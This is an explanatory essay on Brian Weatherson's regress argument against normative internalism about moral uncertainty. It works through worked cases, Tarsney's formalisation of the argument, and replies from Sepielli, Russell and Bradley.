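# Brian Weatherson's regress argument against normative internalism

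## Moral uncertainty and the dispute between internalists and externalists

Brian Weatherson's regress argument concerns people who do not know which moral theory is true. Many philosophers think that such people should take their doubts into account when they act, much as a careful driver allows for the chance of ice on the road. Weatherson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, replies that these people may also doubt how to take their doubts into account, then doubt how to handle that further doubt, and so on without end. He concludes that every theory of what to do must at some point judge people by a standard they may sincerely reject, and that this standard should be the true morality.

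According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act under moral uncertainty. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the question in the late twentieth century, often in writing about abortion, and have discussed it steadily since Ted Lockhart published *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. Almost everyone in these debates assumed that moral doubt matters and argued only about how, but Weatherson is one of a small group who deny that it matters.

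### Carla and Martha

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, compares two cases. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle that she is fairly sure contains sweetener. But a week ago a similar bottle held arsenic, and she thinks she got rid of it but cannot be certain. Martha is choosing between steak and tofu. She prefers steak, but knows that there are ethical questions about eating meat. She has read the biology and the philosophy and concluded that eating steak is not wrong, though she has some doubt, as she does about any philosophical conclusion. Weatherson stipulates that both women are right, since the bottle holds sweetener and eating meat is permissible in Martha's world.

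Carla also knows that she can safely leave out the syrup, and Martha knows that she can safely order the tofu. So if either does wrong by going ahead, it can only be because of the risk she takes. The cases seem to match, since in both there is a small chance of killing something whose death matters a great deal. Carla plainly should not use the syrup, so if they do match, Martha should not order the steak.

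Weatherson treats the cases of Carla and Martha differently. He thinks Carla does something seriously wrong even though nobody gets hurt, while Martha does nothing wrong, and he admits that this is not intuitive. He distinguishes Carla's doubt, which is about the facts, from Martha's, which is about what matters morally. Martha knows what happens to the cow but is unsure how much it counts. Doubt about eating meat can also be factual. Someone who thinks that killing is wrong because it kills a soul, and who suspects that cows have souls, has a doubt like Carla's, and Weatherson agrees that this person would act immorally by eating the steak.

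Weatherson uses another pair of cases to argue that mistakes of fact differ from mistakes of morality. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant, not knowing that it has received bad supplies, and the spouse falls ill. Hannibal, a father in the 1950s with the sexist attitudes of his time, saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, and the daughter cannot afford to go. Weatherson argues that when they see their errors, Hannah has no reason to reproach herself, but Hannibal should feel ashamed and guilty. That seems right, but it bears only indirectly on Martha, because Hannibal is confident in a false moral belief while she holds a true one with some doubt. One could agree that confident moral error is no defence and still think that doubt calls for caution.

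### Norms about norms

The simplest way to turn Martha's doubt into a reason to eat tofu would be a principle like this: if one option might be wrong and another is definitely permissible, it is wrong to choose the first. Weatherson shows that the principle undermines itself. Suppose Martha is certain of the principle, nearly sure that eating meat is permissible, sure that eating vegetables is permissible, and aware of all these attitudes. She can then deduce that eating meat is wrong for her now, so she ought to be certain that it is wrong. But this conflicts with her being nearly sure that it is permissible. Nobody who accepts the principle and knows her own mind could be coherently unsure in a case like Martha's, which is absurd for such a hard question.

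Most philosophers who think that moral doubt matters avoid this trap by separating two senses of "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without fully curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which. In the objective sense, Jill ought to prescribe whichever drug is the cure. In the subjective sense, which takes account of her uncertainty, she ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that A is objectively the wrong choice. If a full cure has a value of 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, and A has 90. Similarly, eating steak may be objectively fine for Martha while it remains an open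 question whether it is subjectively fine.

Stating the dispute about that subjective question requires a few terms, most of them from Tarsney's *Metanormative Regress*. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. A norm is a principle that sorts options into permissible and impermissible. The verdicts of a first-order norm do not depend on the agent's beliefs about norms, though they may depend on her beliefs about facts. Utilitarianism is a first-order norm, even in a version that requires people to maximise expected welfare. A second-order norm settles what to do given one's credences in first-order norms, a third-order norm does the same given one's credences in second-order norms, and so on. Choiceworthiness is how strongly the actual reasons favour an option, and different moral theories assign it differently. Metanormativism is the view that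 what an agent ought to do, in some important sense, depends on her credences in norms. Elizabeth Harman, who rejects the view, calls it uncertaintism.

Metanormativists disagree about which second-order norm is correct. One candidate, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the moral theory one finds most probable. Another, My Favourite Option, is to choose the option most likely to be permissible. A third is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which is an option's average choiceworthiness across moral theories, weighted by one's credence in each theory.

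These norms conflict in the case of Martha's dinner. Suppose that she has a credence of 0.9 in a theory that permits both meals and gives steak a choiceworthiness of 1, because she enjoys it more, and a credence of 0.1 in a theory on which eating steak is a grave wrong, with a choiceworthiness of −100. Both theories give tofu a choiceworthiness of 0. My Favourite Theory permits her to eat the steak. My Favourite Option requires tofu, because tofu is certain to be permissible and steak has only a 0.9 chance of being permissible. The third norm also requires tofu, because the expected choiceworthiness of steak is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−100) = −9.1. If her credence in the strict theory were only 0.005, the expected choiceworthiness of steak would be 0.995 − 0.5 = 0.495. The third norm would then favour steak, while My Favourite Option would still require tofu.

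The sums assume that the two theories measure choiceworthiness on one scale, and some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think nothing could justify that assumption. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option can both favour an act that is probably slightly better than the alternative but carries a 49 per cent chance of an atrocity. Johan Gustafsson, who defended My Favourite Theory with Olle Torpman in 2014, gave it up in 2022, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Doubt about second-order norms is thus common, even among the people who know them best.

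### Two meanings of "externalism"

Weatherson defines normative externalism as the view that the most important norms for guiding and evaluating action and belief are external to the agent. They apply to her even if she doesn't know what they are or her evidence about them is misleading. Normative internalism holds instead that the standards that matter for judging an agent depend on her own beliefs or evidence about those standards. His later book, *Normative Externalism* (Weatherson 2019), contrasts living up to the correct principles with living up to one's own. On his view, one should conform to one's principles if they are good, but "that's because they are good, not because they are one's own" (quoted in Field's 2020 review). His chief example of a man who lived by his own principles is Robespierre, the architect of the Terror.

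On this usage, anyone who thinks Martha's moral doubts settle what she ought to do is an internalist, whichever second-order norm they favour. The label does not concern factual beliefs, and Weatherson agrees that Carla's uncertainty about the bottle matters.

In a review of *Normative Externalism*, Russell (2020) noted that the book describes its thesis in two ways that are not quite equivalent. At the start, the thesis is about which standards are most important. Later, the core idea is that moral norms do not depend on what people think, or should think, those norms are. Russell illustrates the difference with a norm about blame. Whether someone is blameless might depend on what she had good reason to believe about right action, but the norm that makes this true could hold regardless of what anyone believed about that norm.

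Tarsney defines internalism and externalism for norms with this structure. A norm is external if it applies to an agent regardless of her beliefs about that norm, and internal otherwise. An internal norm might, for example, have no verdict for anyone whose credence in it is below 0.5. Internalism is the thesis that all true norms are internal, and externalism is the thesis that at least one true norm is external. First-order externalism is the much stronger claim that a true first-order norm applies to everyone and classifies every option in every choice, so that a second-order norm could only repeat or contradict its verdicts.

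So on Tarsney's definitions, one can be an externalist and still hold that moral uncertainty matters. Suppose someone thinks that Martha must maximise expected choiceworthiness even if she has never heard of that norm, or has considered and rejected it. This person is an externalist about the second-order norm, but still thinks that what Martha ought to do depends on her credences in moral theories. Tarsney defends a position of this kind, which he calls enkratic externalism. The positions are classified in the two vocabularies as follows.

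| Position | Weatherson's label | Tarsney's label |
|---|---|---|
| The true morality settles what to do, whatever the agent believes about morality | Externalism | First-order externalism |
| A second-order norm binds everyone, whatever they believe about it | Internalism | Externalism, combined with metanormativism |
| Every norm binds only those who believe it sufficiently | Internalism | Internalism |

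The middle row matters most for the regress. An argument that some norm must bind people regardless of their beliefs about it refutes internalism in Tarsney's sense, but it does not refute the middle position. Weatherson's own view requires a further reason for choosing a first-order norm.

### Guidance and regress

Weatherson's externalism is of little use to Martha as advice, because it implies that she should do the right thing when her question was what the right thing is. In *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, Sepielli (2016) argues that moral doubt matters mainly because people need norms to guide their actions when they are morally uncertain, and only norms that are sensitive to that uncertainty can guide them. The need for such guidance also motivates Bradley (2026) in *Internalism without cartesianism privilege*, which uses "internalism" even more broadly, for any view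 on which what we ought to do depends on our internal mental states.

Sepielli concedes in a footnote that the demand for guidance may lead to a regress. If Martha needs a second-order norm because she is unsure which moral theory is true, she would seem to need a third-order norm once she is unsure which second-order norm is true. Gustafsson's change of mind suggests that she should be unsure about second-order norms too.

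An infinite regress is not automatically an objection to a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the natural numbers as a harmless case, since every number has a successor and the series never ends. In other cases, whether the regress is harmful depends on what the theory was meant to explain. Suppose someone explains "the apple is red" by saying that the apple is bound to the property of redness. This is another statement of the same form, so it needs the same explanation, and so on endlessly. The account is useless to someone who doesn't already understand such statements, because each step presupposes that understanding. But the regress may do no damage if the aim is to explain what in the world makes the statements true, since a single fact can make all of them true. A journal article also called *Infinite Regress Arguments* describes the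 damaging use of a regress as a demonstration that a proposed solution never solves its problem.

By that test, an endless series of higher-order norms is harmless in itself. Weatherson accepts such a series in his account of hypocrisy, by which he means roughly acting against one's own values. Someone can be a hypocrite without believing it if she misjudges what her values imply and acts against them. Someone else can act as her values imply while thinking that they imply something different, and Weatherson is willing to call that second-order hypocrisy and to allow still higher orders. This series is harmless because whether a person is a hypocrite at one level does not depend on the level above. The regress of norms becomes vicious only if Martha may not act on a norm until a higher one has dealt with her doubts about it, because she then never gets the guidance she was promised at the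 first step.

Weatherson first uses the regress defensively, to answer the objection that externalism gives people no standard to live by. His reply relies on an example with four options, in which rival second-order norms favor conflicting choices. If internalists cannot provide guidance at every level either, then the lack of guidance is not a special fault of externalism.

In a separate, better-known argument, Weatherson claims that Martha could turn down the steak only out of concern for rightness as such, whatever it turns out to be. Following Michael Smith, he regards that motive as a fetish, since good people care about things like honesty and the welfare of others. Sepielli replies that a person with some credence that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering itself, and that even a bad motive for following a norm would not show the norm to be false. The regress argument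 needs no premise about motives, so metanormativists still have to answer it even if they accept Sepielli's reply.

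## Weatherson's argument that the demand for guidance has no end

Internalists complain that externalism gives people no standard to live by. Weatherson replies that internalists themselves disagree about what morally uncertain people should do, and have no internalist way to settle the disagreement. He credits much of this reply to Elizabeth Harman's work on internalist norms, and illustrates it with a schematic case in which a woman must choose one of four options.

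### Four options and three theories

Option A is the right one. An externalist would praise her for taking it, and a fully informed internalist would take it too. But she thinks A is horrible, so she considers only B, C and D. She has a credence of 0.5 in moral theory X, 0.1 in Y and 0.4 in Z. Each theory assigns each option a moral value and permits the option if that value is zero or more.

| Option | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected value |
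|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

X and Y both permit B, so its probability of being permissible is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Only X permits C, and only Z permits D. The expected values are 0.4 × (−20) = −8 for B, 0.1 × (−30) + 0.4 × (−10) = −7 for C, and 0.5 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1 for D. Weatherson's archived manuscript prints −2 for D, which does not follow from his own table, but D has the highest expected value with either figure.

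B therefore ranks first and D last under a rule of choosing the option most likely to be permissible, while D ranks first and B last under a rule of maximising expected value. In the philosophical literature, the woman finds that Ted Lockhart recommends the first rule and Andrew Sepielli the second. She could look for a theory of how to resolve their dispute, but Weatherson thinks finding one is as hard as resolving the dispute itself. She settles on her own rule, which is to avoid any option that ranks last under a plausible second-order rule. That excludes B and D, so she does C, which ranks first under neither Lockhart's rule nor Sepielli's.

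Lockhart is a poor representative of the first rule. Weatherson (2002), in his review *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences, by Ted Lockhart*, reported it as the book's main principle, but he also reported Lockhart's amendment that one should maximise expected rightness instead if rightness comes in degrees. Tarsney lists Lockhart among the philosophers who considered the first rule and rejected it. Since moral value comes in degrees in the example, Lockhart's amended principle would presumably recommend D, as Sepielli does.

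The argument requires only two conflicting rules that a reasonable person might take seriously, so it does not depend on the label, and My Favourite Theory can replace the rule attributed to Lockhart. The woman's favourite theory is X, which permits B and C and forbids D. If she is torn between My Favourite Theory and maximising expected value, avoiding the worst still leads her to C.

### Faulting her or excusing her

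An internalist who believes in maximising expected value can say that she made a mistake in choosing C, because D had a much higher expected value. But she has thought about his rule and is not convinced. He is holding her to a standard she does not accept, which was the complaint against externalism.

He can instead excuse her by saying that C was a sensible choice for someone with her doubts about the rules. Her own rule of avoiding the worst then becomes the test of whether she did well, and she can doubt that rule too. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in maximising expected value and 0.4 in the rival rule. She could also reasonably handle her doubt by following the second-order rule she finds more probable, which leads to D. Two third-order rules now conflict, and she needs a fourth-order rule to choose between them.

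Excuses also depend on external standards. Weatherson follows Harman in denying that moral ignorance excuses wrongdoing. But he points out that even Susan Wolf and Cheshire Calhoun, who defend the excuse, allow it only in special circumstances, and that a wrongdoer may be unable to tell whether she is in them. Geyer's *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Culpability* (2018) discusses a broader argument of Harman's against every view on which an agent's moral beliefs and evidence are relevant to what she ought to do. The regress argument is compatible with the relevance of such beliefs. It raises a difficulty for the internalist because, if they are relevant, beliefs about how to handle moral doubt seem relevant for the same reason.

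The example also shows how demanding externalism is. A is the only right option, yet X, Y and Z each permit at least one of the others, so none of the three theories can be true. The externalist faults the woman for not living up to a theory in which she has no credence. Weatherson accepts this because he thinks every theory has this consequence for somebody. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism has to include a verdict on people who doubt utilitarianism, and Sepielli's second-order theory has to include one on people who doubt it. He concludes that "every theorist has to be a little bit externalist". Anyone who looks for a thoroughly subjective standard, he writes, will end up like Ponce de León, the explorer who, in legend, searched for the fountain of youth.

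Weatherson would prefer this unavoidable external standard to be about what is genuinely valuable rather than a technical rule for resolving moral uncertainty. The example does not support that preference, because it fits equally well with the view that everyone is required to maximise expected value.

### Guidance and judgement

Weatherson's passage contains two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that a person who is uncertain at every level never reaches a rule that can guide her. The second is that, under any theory, people who reject it must be judged by a standard they do not accept. Tarsney's own regress argument grew out of Weatherson's remarks and develops the first argument, but Tarsney now thinks that Weatherson was making the second.

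The end of the passage supports Tarsney's reading, because it is about how to judge people who give some credence to a rival theory. But Weatherson introduces the passage as a "nasty regress" and uses it to answer a complaint about guidance, so he seems to have intended both points.

The argument about guidance requires an endless series of doubts. It fails if the woman becomes certain of some higher-order rule, or if all the rules she takes seriously at some level favour the same option. The argument about judgement requires only one person who sincerely rejects one true norm. But it answers the original complaint less well, because a standard can apply to people who reject it and still guide everyone who accepts it. The fact that every theory applies standards to some people who reject them therefore does not show that all theories are equally bad at giving guidance.

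### The Argument from Fallibility

Tarsney gives a precise version of the argument about judgement, which he calls the Argument from Fallibility. It concerns rational permissibility, which is roughly whether a choice is an appropriate response to the agent's own beliefs. A slightly simplified version follows.

1. If internalism is true, there is some threshold t such that a true norm permits an option only when the agent's credence that the option is permissible is at least t, and forbids an option only when her credence that it is impermissible is at least t.
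2. People can have false beliefs about what is rational for them. In particular, someone can have a credence above 1 − t that an option is permissible when it is in fact impermissible, or the other way round.
3. So some true norm forbids an option although the agent's credence that it is impermissible is below t, and some true norm permits an option although her credence that it is permissible is below t.
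4. Therefore internalism is false.

Suppose that t is 0.5 and that C is irrational for the woman in Weatherson's example, but that she has a credence of 0.7 that it is permissible. Her credence that it is impermissible is only 0.3, so by the first premise, no true norm forbids her to choose C. But since C is irrational for her, some true norm does forbid it.

An internalist might reject the second premise and insist that nobody can be that wrong about what is rational for her. Tarsney has two objections. The first is that this reply allows a strange inference. If someone knows that the threshold is 0.5 and has a credence of 0.47 that rationality requires her to choose an option, she can become certain that it doesn't just by looking at her own credence.

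Tarsney notes the resemblance to Weatherson's objection to ProbWrong, which is Weatherson's name for the principle of caution under which Martha could not coherently be unsure about eating meat. Weatherson argues more generally that any principle of the form "if one option might be X and the other is definitely not X, it is X to choose the first" has the same problem, whatever X is. A principle can avoid the problem by using two different terms, as in the principle that it is irrational to choose what might be wrong. Weatherson attributes something like this principle to Lockhart.

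That repair, a separate "ought" for people in doubt, lets metanormativists avoid the problem with ProbWrong, but it is also the first step of the regress. The woman may also be unsure what is irrational. A principle that it is irrational to choose what might be irrational would fail just as ProbWrong did, so a principle of caution about irrationality would need a third term, and a principle of caution about that would need a fourth.

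Tarsney's other objection is that infallibility would leave beliefs about rationality with no subject matter. If an option is rational for someone exactly when she believes it is, her belief has nothing to be right or wrong about. A weaker internalism, which claims only that no norm can forbid what a person is certain is permissible, does not help much. It implies that anyone who becomes certain that she may do something is thereby correct, however foolishly she became certain.

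Both objections are strong, but the argument applies only to internalists who accept the first premise. Tarsney finds it hard to see what would motivate internalism without that premise. Metanormativists who hold that a second-order norm binds everyone do not need the premise.

### Weatherson's own view of hypocrisy

In the same paper Weatherson answers the charge that his own position leads to a regress. He considers someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway, and luckily for him, it is permissible. Externalism seems to imply that this person is beyond reproach, which sounds wrong. Weatherson calls him a hypocrite. Huckleberry Finn also acts against his moral beliefs when he helps Jim escape from slavery, but he does so for a great good. The meat-eater gives up on morality, as he sees it, for a tastier meal, and Weatherson thinks this reveals a bad character.

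The critic objects that a norm against hypocrisy needs further norms for people who misjudge what their own values imply. Weatherson answers by taking an externalist view of hypocrisy. He allows for higher orders of hypocrisy, but on his view we can decide whether someone is a first-order hypocrite without settling them.

Weatherson also has to answer the charge that Martha is a hypocrite. He says that doing what one disvalues is clearly hypocritical, and that doing what one believes to be less valuable seems similar. But Martha only has some credence that eating steak is worse, and he denies that this is enough for hypocrisy. A small change in credence about what is valuable, he argues, need not change what a person values. He adapts an example from Lara Buchak about Annie, who values her close relationship with her brother Jack. Annie receives evidence that slightly raises her credence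 that Jack did something horrible. She would not value the relationship if he had done it, but she is still pretty sure that he is innocent and values it as much as before.

This is a good answer to the regress, but metanormativists can use it too. Weatherson's standard of hypocrisy depends on an agent's beliefs about value, but it applies regardless of what she believes about the standard itself. Maximising expected choiceworthiness could have the same structure. Weatherson therefore cannot dismiss such a standard as incoherent and has to argue that it matters less than the true morality. In his 2019 book, he goes further and denies that hypocrisy is a vice. According to Russell, Weatherson argues there that we wish people like Robespierre had been more hypocritical and failed to live up to their principles. Russell replies that hypocrisy may be a vice only when the principles are good.

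### From the 2002 review to the 2019 book

Weatherson's main objection in his review of Lockhart was about moral fetishism, and the regress argument does not appear there. He imagined Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a stranger on the subway convinces her that morality requires her to visit the neediest patient instead. She visits her friend anyway, feeling a little guilty. Weatherson thought her action was immune from criticism, although it violated Lockhart's principle.

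Lockhart's book already contained something close to a higher-order rule. According to Weatherson's review, Lockhart considered people who cannot work out which action maximises expected rightness, perhaps because they lack perfect access to their own probabilities. He advised them to choose the action that most probably maximises it or, more generally, the one with the highest "expected expected" rightness. This advice addresses doubt about how to apply the rule rather than doubt about the rule itself. Weatherson remarked that one might quibble with it but did not pursue the point. Tarsney nevertheless cites Lockhart's book as one of the works that note the threat of regress.

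Weatherson came to the argument through epistemology. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) discusses the Equal Weight View, which says that people who disagree with an epistemic peer, roughly someone as well placed as they are to judge the question, should move their credence halfway to the peer's. But some peers reject the Equal Weight View. If a believer with credence 0.9 in the view meets a peer with credence 0.1, the view requires her to drop to 0.5, so she can no longer be confident that this is how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson wrote the first version of the paper as a short note around New Year 2007, intending it as a blog post. A post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Disagreement at Thoughts, Arguments and Rants*, described the strategy as seeing whether a theory can coherently apply to itself.

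In a footnote to the 2014 paper, Weatherson calls the two objections similar and says that the connection led him to focus on normative internalism in general. But the Equal Weight View covers disagreement about any proposition, including itself, while a rule for maximising expected moral value covers doubts about moral value and does not imply that one should also hedge against doubts about the rule. The ethical argument therefore needs the extra premise that whatever makes moral doubt matter also makes doubt about the rule matter. Internalists who appeal to the need for guidance seem committed to this premise, because a person unsure of the rule needs guidance as much as a person unsure of morality. Internalists who take moral doubt seriously for some other reason may not be.

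The regress was at first just a reply to an objection, but in *Normative Externalism* Weatherson (2019) gave it its own section in the opening chapter, after sections on guidance and on the symmetry between moral and factual uncertainty. A related regress appears in the book's second half. Weatherson thinks internalists must hold that once a person has judged that something is so, she should set aside the evidence on which she based the judgement. He argues that this principle leads either to an endless regress or to absurd results, such as expecting a team to win more games than it plays.

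Russell denies that internalists need the principle. In one of Weatherson's cases, Milica has good reason to believe what her friend Danail told her, but then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson thinks she should remain as confident as before, but Russell thinks she should become less confident because she has reason to distrust her own reasoning. He thinks that reason is enough, without a general rule about ignoring her earlier evidence. If he is right, people can respond to doubts about their own judgement without starting a regress, at least in some cases.

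### Two attempts to save guidance

The book also presents a dilemma for moderate internalists, who think people should follow the principles it is rational for them to accept. Russell describes Antoine, who decides that a man threatening to prank 101 people should be killed, and believes his evidence supports this. If the rational principles are those a person thinks his evidence supports, Antoine does well by killing the man. If they are the principles his evidence really supports, the standard is external.

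Russell proposes doing the best one can as a standard between the two. Antoine probably gave the matter too little thought, but someone who carefully considers the evidence she has, and the evidence she should have, is blameless even if she reaches the wrong conclusion. This is a plausible account of blame, and it may well excuse the woman who chose C. But it would not have helped her choose among B, C and D, and Russell wonders whether "do the best you can" offers any guidance. Weatherson's point about judgement also applies to Russell's standard, since someone could sincerely believe that only results matter and reject that standard too.

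Russell's complaint that externalism gives no guidance still has some force. The regress shows at most that internalism also stops giving guidance at some point, but it does so later than externalism. Internalism gives the answer D to a woman who is unsure about X, Y and Z but sure that she should maximise expected value. Externalism gives an answer only to people who already know the true morality.

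Bradley defends guidance against a different objection, that people do not always know their own mental states. A rule such as "if you are cold, dance" cannot guide someone who is cold but in no position to know it. Bradley grants that any particular rule of this kind can fail, but argues that in every situation some rule can guide. Someone who cannot tell whether she is cold may still know that she is not hot, and a rule about not being hot can guide her. He combines these rules into an "Uber-norm", a vast list that pairs each body of evidence a person could have access to with what she ought to do.

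Bradley is mainly concerned with rules for belief, though he thinks his arguments extend to action. The Uber-norm, applied to Weatherson's example, would contain an entry for someone with exactly this woman's evidence, including her evidence about rival rules. The entry would apply to her even if she rejected the Uber-norm, so this form of internalism would still be slightly externalist. Bradley also denies that she must know explicitly which entry applies. He argues that speakers follow rules of grammar they cannot state, and that Huckleberry Finn follows the true moral rules while believing he is doing wrong. But if Huck's responsiveness to those rules counts as guidance, the true moral rules can guide people who doubt or reject them, and externalists can also claim to offer guidance.

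## The regress in premises, and attempts to bring it to an end

Weatherson's four-option example illustrates the regress but doesn't specify exactly which assumptions the regress needs. Tarsney states them as four premises, which together imply that internalism, in his sense, is false. An internalist therefore has to reject one of the four.

### Tarsney's premises

Tarsney says that a norm authorises an option if it permits the option, or would permit it if the agent believed the norm firmly enough for it to apply to her. A norm can therefore authorise Martha's choice of tofu even if it does not yet apply to her. The Regress Argument, slightly simplified, runs as follows.

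- P1. An agent may rationally choose an option only if some true norm authorises it and that norm applies to her, given her beliefs.
- P2. Suppose internalism is true and an unbounded agent has some credence in a norm that would forbid the option. Then a true norm of the same order that authorises the option does not apply to her, unless a true norm of some higher order authorises it in light of her doubts and does apply to her.
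- P3. For every option, and at every order, rationality requires the agent to have some credence in a norm that would forbid it.
- P4. An unbounded agent can at least sometimes make a choice that meets all the requirements of rationality, both in what she believes and in what she does.
- Conclusion. Internalism is false.

Suppose that internalism is true and that Martha, now an unbounded agent, is inclined to order the tofu. By P3, she has some credence in a moral theory that forbids it, perhaps because farmers clear forests to grow soya. By P2, she needs a second-order norm that authorises tofu despite this doubt. But she also has some credence in a second-order norm that forbids tofu, so she needs a third-order norm, and so on. She never reaches a norm that applies to her, so by P1 she may not order the tofu. The same reasoning rules out the steak and going hungry. Nothing she could do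 would be rational, which contradicts P4.

P2 is weaker than it may look, because Martha need not be certain of any particular norm. If she divides her credence among three norms that all permit tofu, she is certain that at least one of the three is true. That claim counts as a norm that permits tofu, so she can act on it. She needs a higher-order norm only when a norm she takes seriously does not permit tofu. She can't end the regress by adopting a norm that takes account of her doubts at all orders at once. In a 2019 draft of his paper, Tarsney points out that she could doubt that norm too, which would start another regress.

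An unbounded agent is an idealised reasoner. Her concepts are at least as rich as ours, her credences obey the rules of probability, she knows every logical truth, she takes in new evidence instantly and effortlessly, and she knows her own mind perfectly. But she has no special insight into ethics or rationality, so she can still be unsure which norms are true. Tarsney needs both parts of this description. If thinking took her time and effort, she might reasonably stop and act on a norm she still doubted, and P2 could fail. If she knew every normative truth, P3 would fail, but she would have no moral uncertainty to deal with.

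Nobody is like this, so Tarsney has to show that his conclusion carries over to ordinary people. Internalism requires more thought than externalism, because people must allow for doubts that they could ignore if externalism were true. It would be odd if the more demanding view held only for the people least able to meet its demands. The 2019 draft adds an example in which My Favourite Option is the true second-order norm and applies to unbounded agents whatever they believe. An ordinary person is almost certain that My Favourite Theory is true instead, and faces a choice in which both norms are easy to apply. If internalism held for her, rationality could require her to choose differently from an unbounded agent in the same situation, even though her limited reasoning powers are irrelevant to the case.

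### Why accept P2 and P3?

P2 relies on the usual motive for internalism, which is that norms should guide choice, and does not follow from the definition of internalism. Tarsney quotes Sepielli's claim that "we cannot guide our behavior by norms about which we are uncertain".

Someone with a different motive can reject P2. Under Alex Guerrero's norm "Don't Know, Don't Kill", for example, people are blameworthy for killing something that might have moral status. As Sepielli notes in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, a person's doubts about such a norm may be irrelevant to whether she deserves blame, so there may be a principled reason to stop the regress at that norm.

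Sepielli's own concern is guidance, and he argues that everyone who shares it faces the regress, even if they care only about factual uncertainty. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity in twenty years, and a million-dollar device would deflect it. Obviously we should build the device. But several decision rules support that verdict, and someone who doubts them all seems to need another rule for choosing among them. This is a fair reply to critics who think the regress arises only from moral uncertainty, but it doesn't stop the regress.

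P3 requires modesty about norms. Many Bayesians, who model rational belief with probabilities, think that only logical truths deserve a credence of 1 and only logical falsehoods a credence of 0. Tarsney finds this view compelling, but he needs only the weaker claim that people should be at least slightly unsure, at each order, whether any given option is permissible. This seems reasonable, since philosophers have much less evidence when they assess norms than physicists have when they assess theories.

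Tarsney can also rely on a weaker premise. He thinks that even if doubt at every order were irrational, the doubter should still have something she may rationally do. So an internalist who shows that some people's doubts come to an end must still explain what is rational for people whose doubts never end.

### Doubts that people do not feel

Much of Sepielli's work is about uncertainty, but he has never felt that the regress forced him to act without guidance. He explains why in *Should You Look Before You Leap?* by distinguishing dispositional from conscious uncertainty. He is dispositionally uncertain about any claim he would not bet his life on. Conscious uncertainty involves a feeling of directionlessness that comes with deliberation. He is only dispositionally uncertain about what the strings on a guitar are, so he can simply play an A7 chord. With a banjo he is uncertain in both ways,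 so he can play the chord only by trying to.

If only conscious uncertainty requires a higher-order norm, P2 is false. Martha can act on a norm that she would not bet her life on, as long as she isn't wondering about it at the time, so the regress stops at the first norm she doesn't consciously doubt.

But Sepielli is not satisfied with this solution. He imagines a doctor who is consciously unsure whether a child should take a certain medicine. In one version she prescribes it despite her doubts. In another she prescribes it after a swig of coffee, or "Eye of the Tiger" on the hospital radio, gives her a rush of confidence. The child's parents would hardly find the second version more comforting. Sepielli concludes that losing one's conscious doubts solves the psychological problem of how to act, but not the normative problem of how to manage moral risk without being reckless.

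He falls back on a more modest claim, that higher-order norms postpone recklessness. Sooner or later people have to take a leap of faith by acting on a norm they doubt, but it is better to leap later. The leap need not be random, since even the hesitant doctor is certain that she should not give the child turpentine. Someone who leaps despite moral doubt usually acts on a plausible second-order norm, such as doing what is most probably right, without considering the alternatives. Once she knows about the alternatives, acting on that norm alone means giving no weight to others that she thinks might be correct. She can take them all into account by going up another level.

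Tarsney thinks this implies that no one can ever fully satisfy the demands of rationality. He finds that plausible for ordinary people but much less so for unbounded agents. Unbounded agents also face a further difficulty, because they can always go up another level without losing anything. If a later leap is always better, then whenever such an agent leaps, she could have done better by waiting, just as someone trying to name the largest number could always have named a larger one.

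### Orders of rationality

Sepielli (2014), in *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*, begins with Solomon, who has to decide whether to jail a murderer called Norman. Punishing Norman would have no good effects. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a sufficient, though weak, reason to punish him, but if retribution is no reason at all, jailing him would be horribly wrong. Solomon consults a book that recommends hedging, which means acting on a less probable moral view if enough is at stake on that view, and so would mean freeing Norman. Solomon thinks hedging is crazy, decides that it is rational to do what is most probably right, and jails him.

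The book's author now has the same difficulty as the internalist who judges the woman in Weatherson's example. She can blame Solomon on the basis of a theory he rejects, or she can excuse him and seem to abandon that theory.

Sepielli answers that rationality comes in several orders, each relative to different beliefs. He can say that freeing Norman was rational relative to Solomon's uncertainty about punishment, while jailing Norman was rational relative to Solomon's beliefs about hedging. In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, Sepielli (2017) adds that the orders are incommensurable, so nothing is most rational overall. He thinks this is tolerable because the orders never seem to conflict from the agent's own point of view. If she is certain of a norm at one order, she can follow it. Otherwise that order gives her nothing to follow, and she has to look to the next.

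This may explain how different orders can support different choices, but it gives no guidance to someone who is uncertain at every order. Sepielli suspected that each move to a higher order would rule out more options, but he left the proof for another occasion.

In his 2019 draft, Tarsney calls a version of this hypothesis Contraction, and argues that it would not stop the regress even if it were true. The set of options that might be permissible could stop shrinking while several were left, and the agent would still not know which of them was permissible. Contraction is also trivially true of someone who has, at every order, some credence in a norm that permits each option, since her set of possibly permissible options always stays the same.

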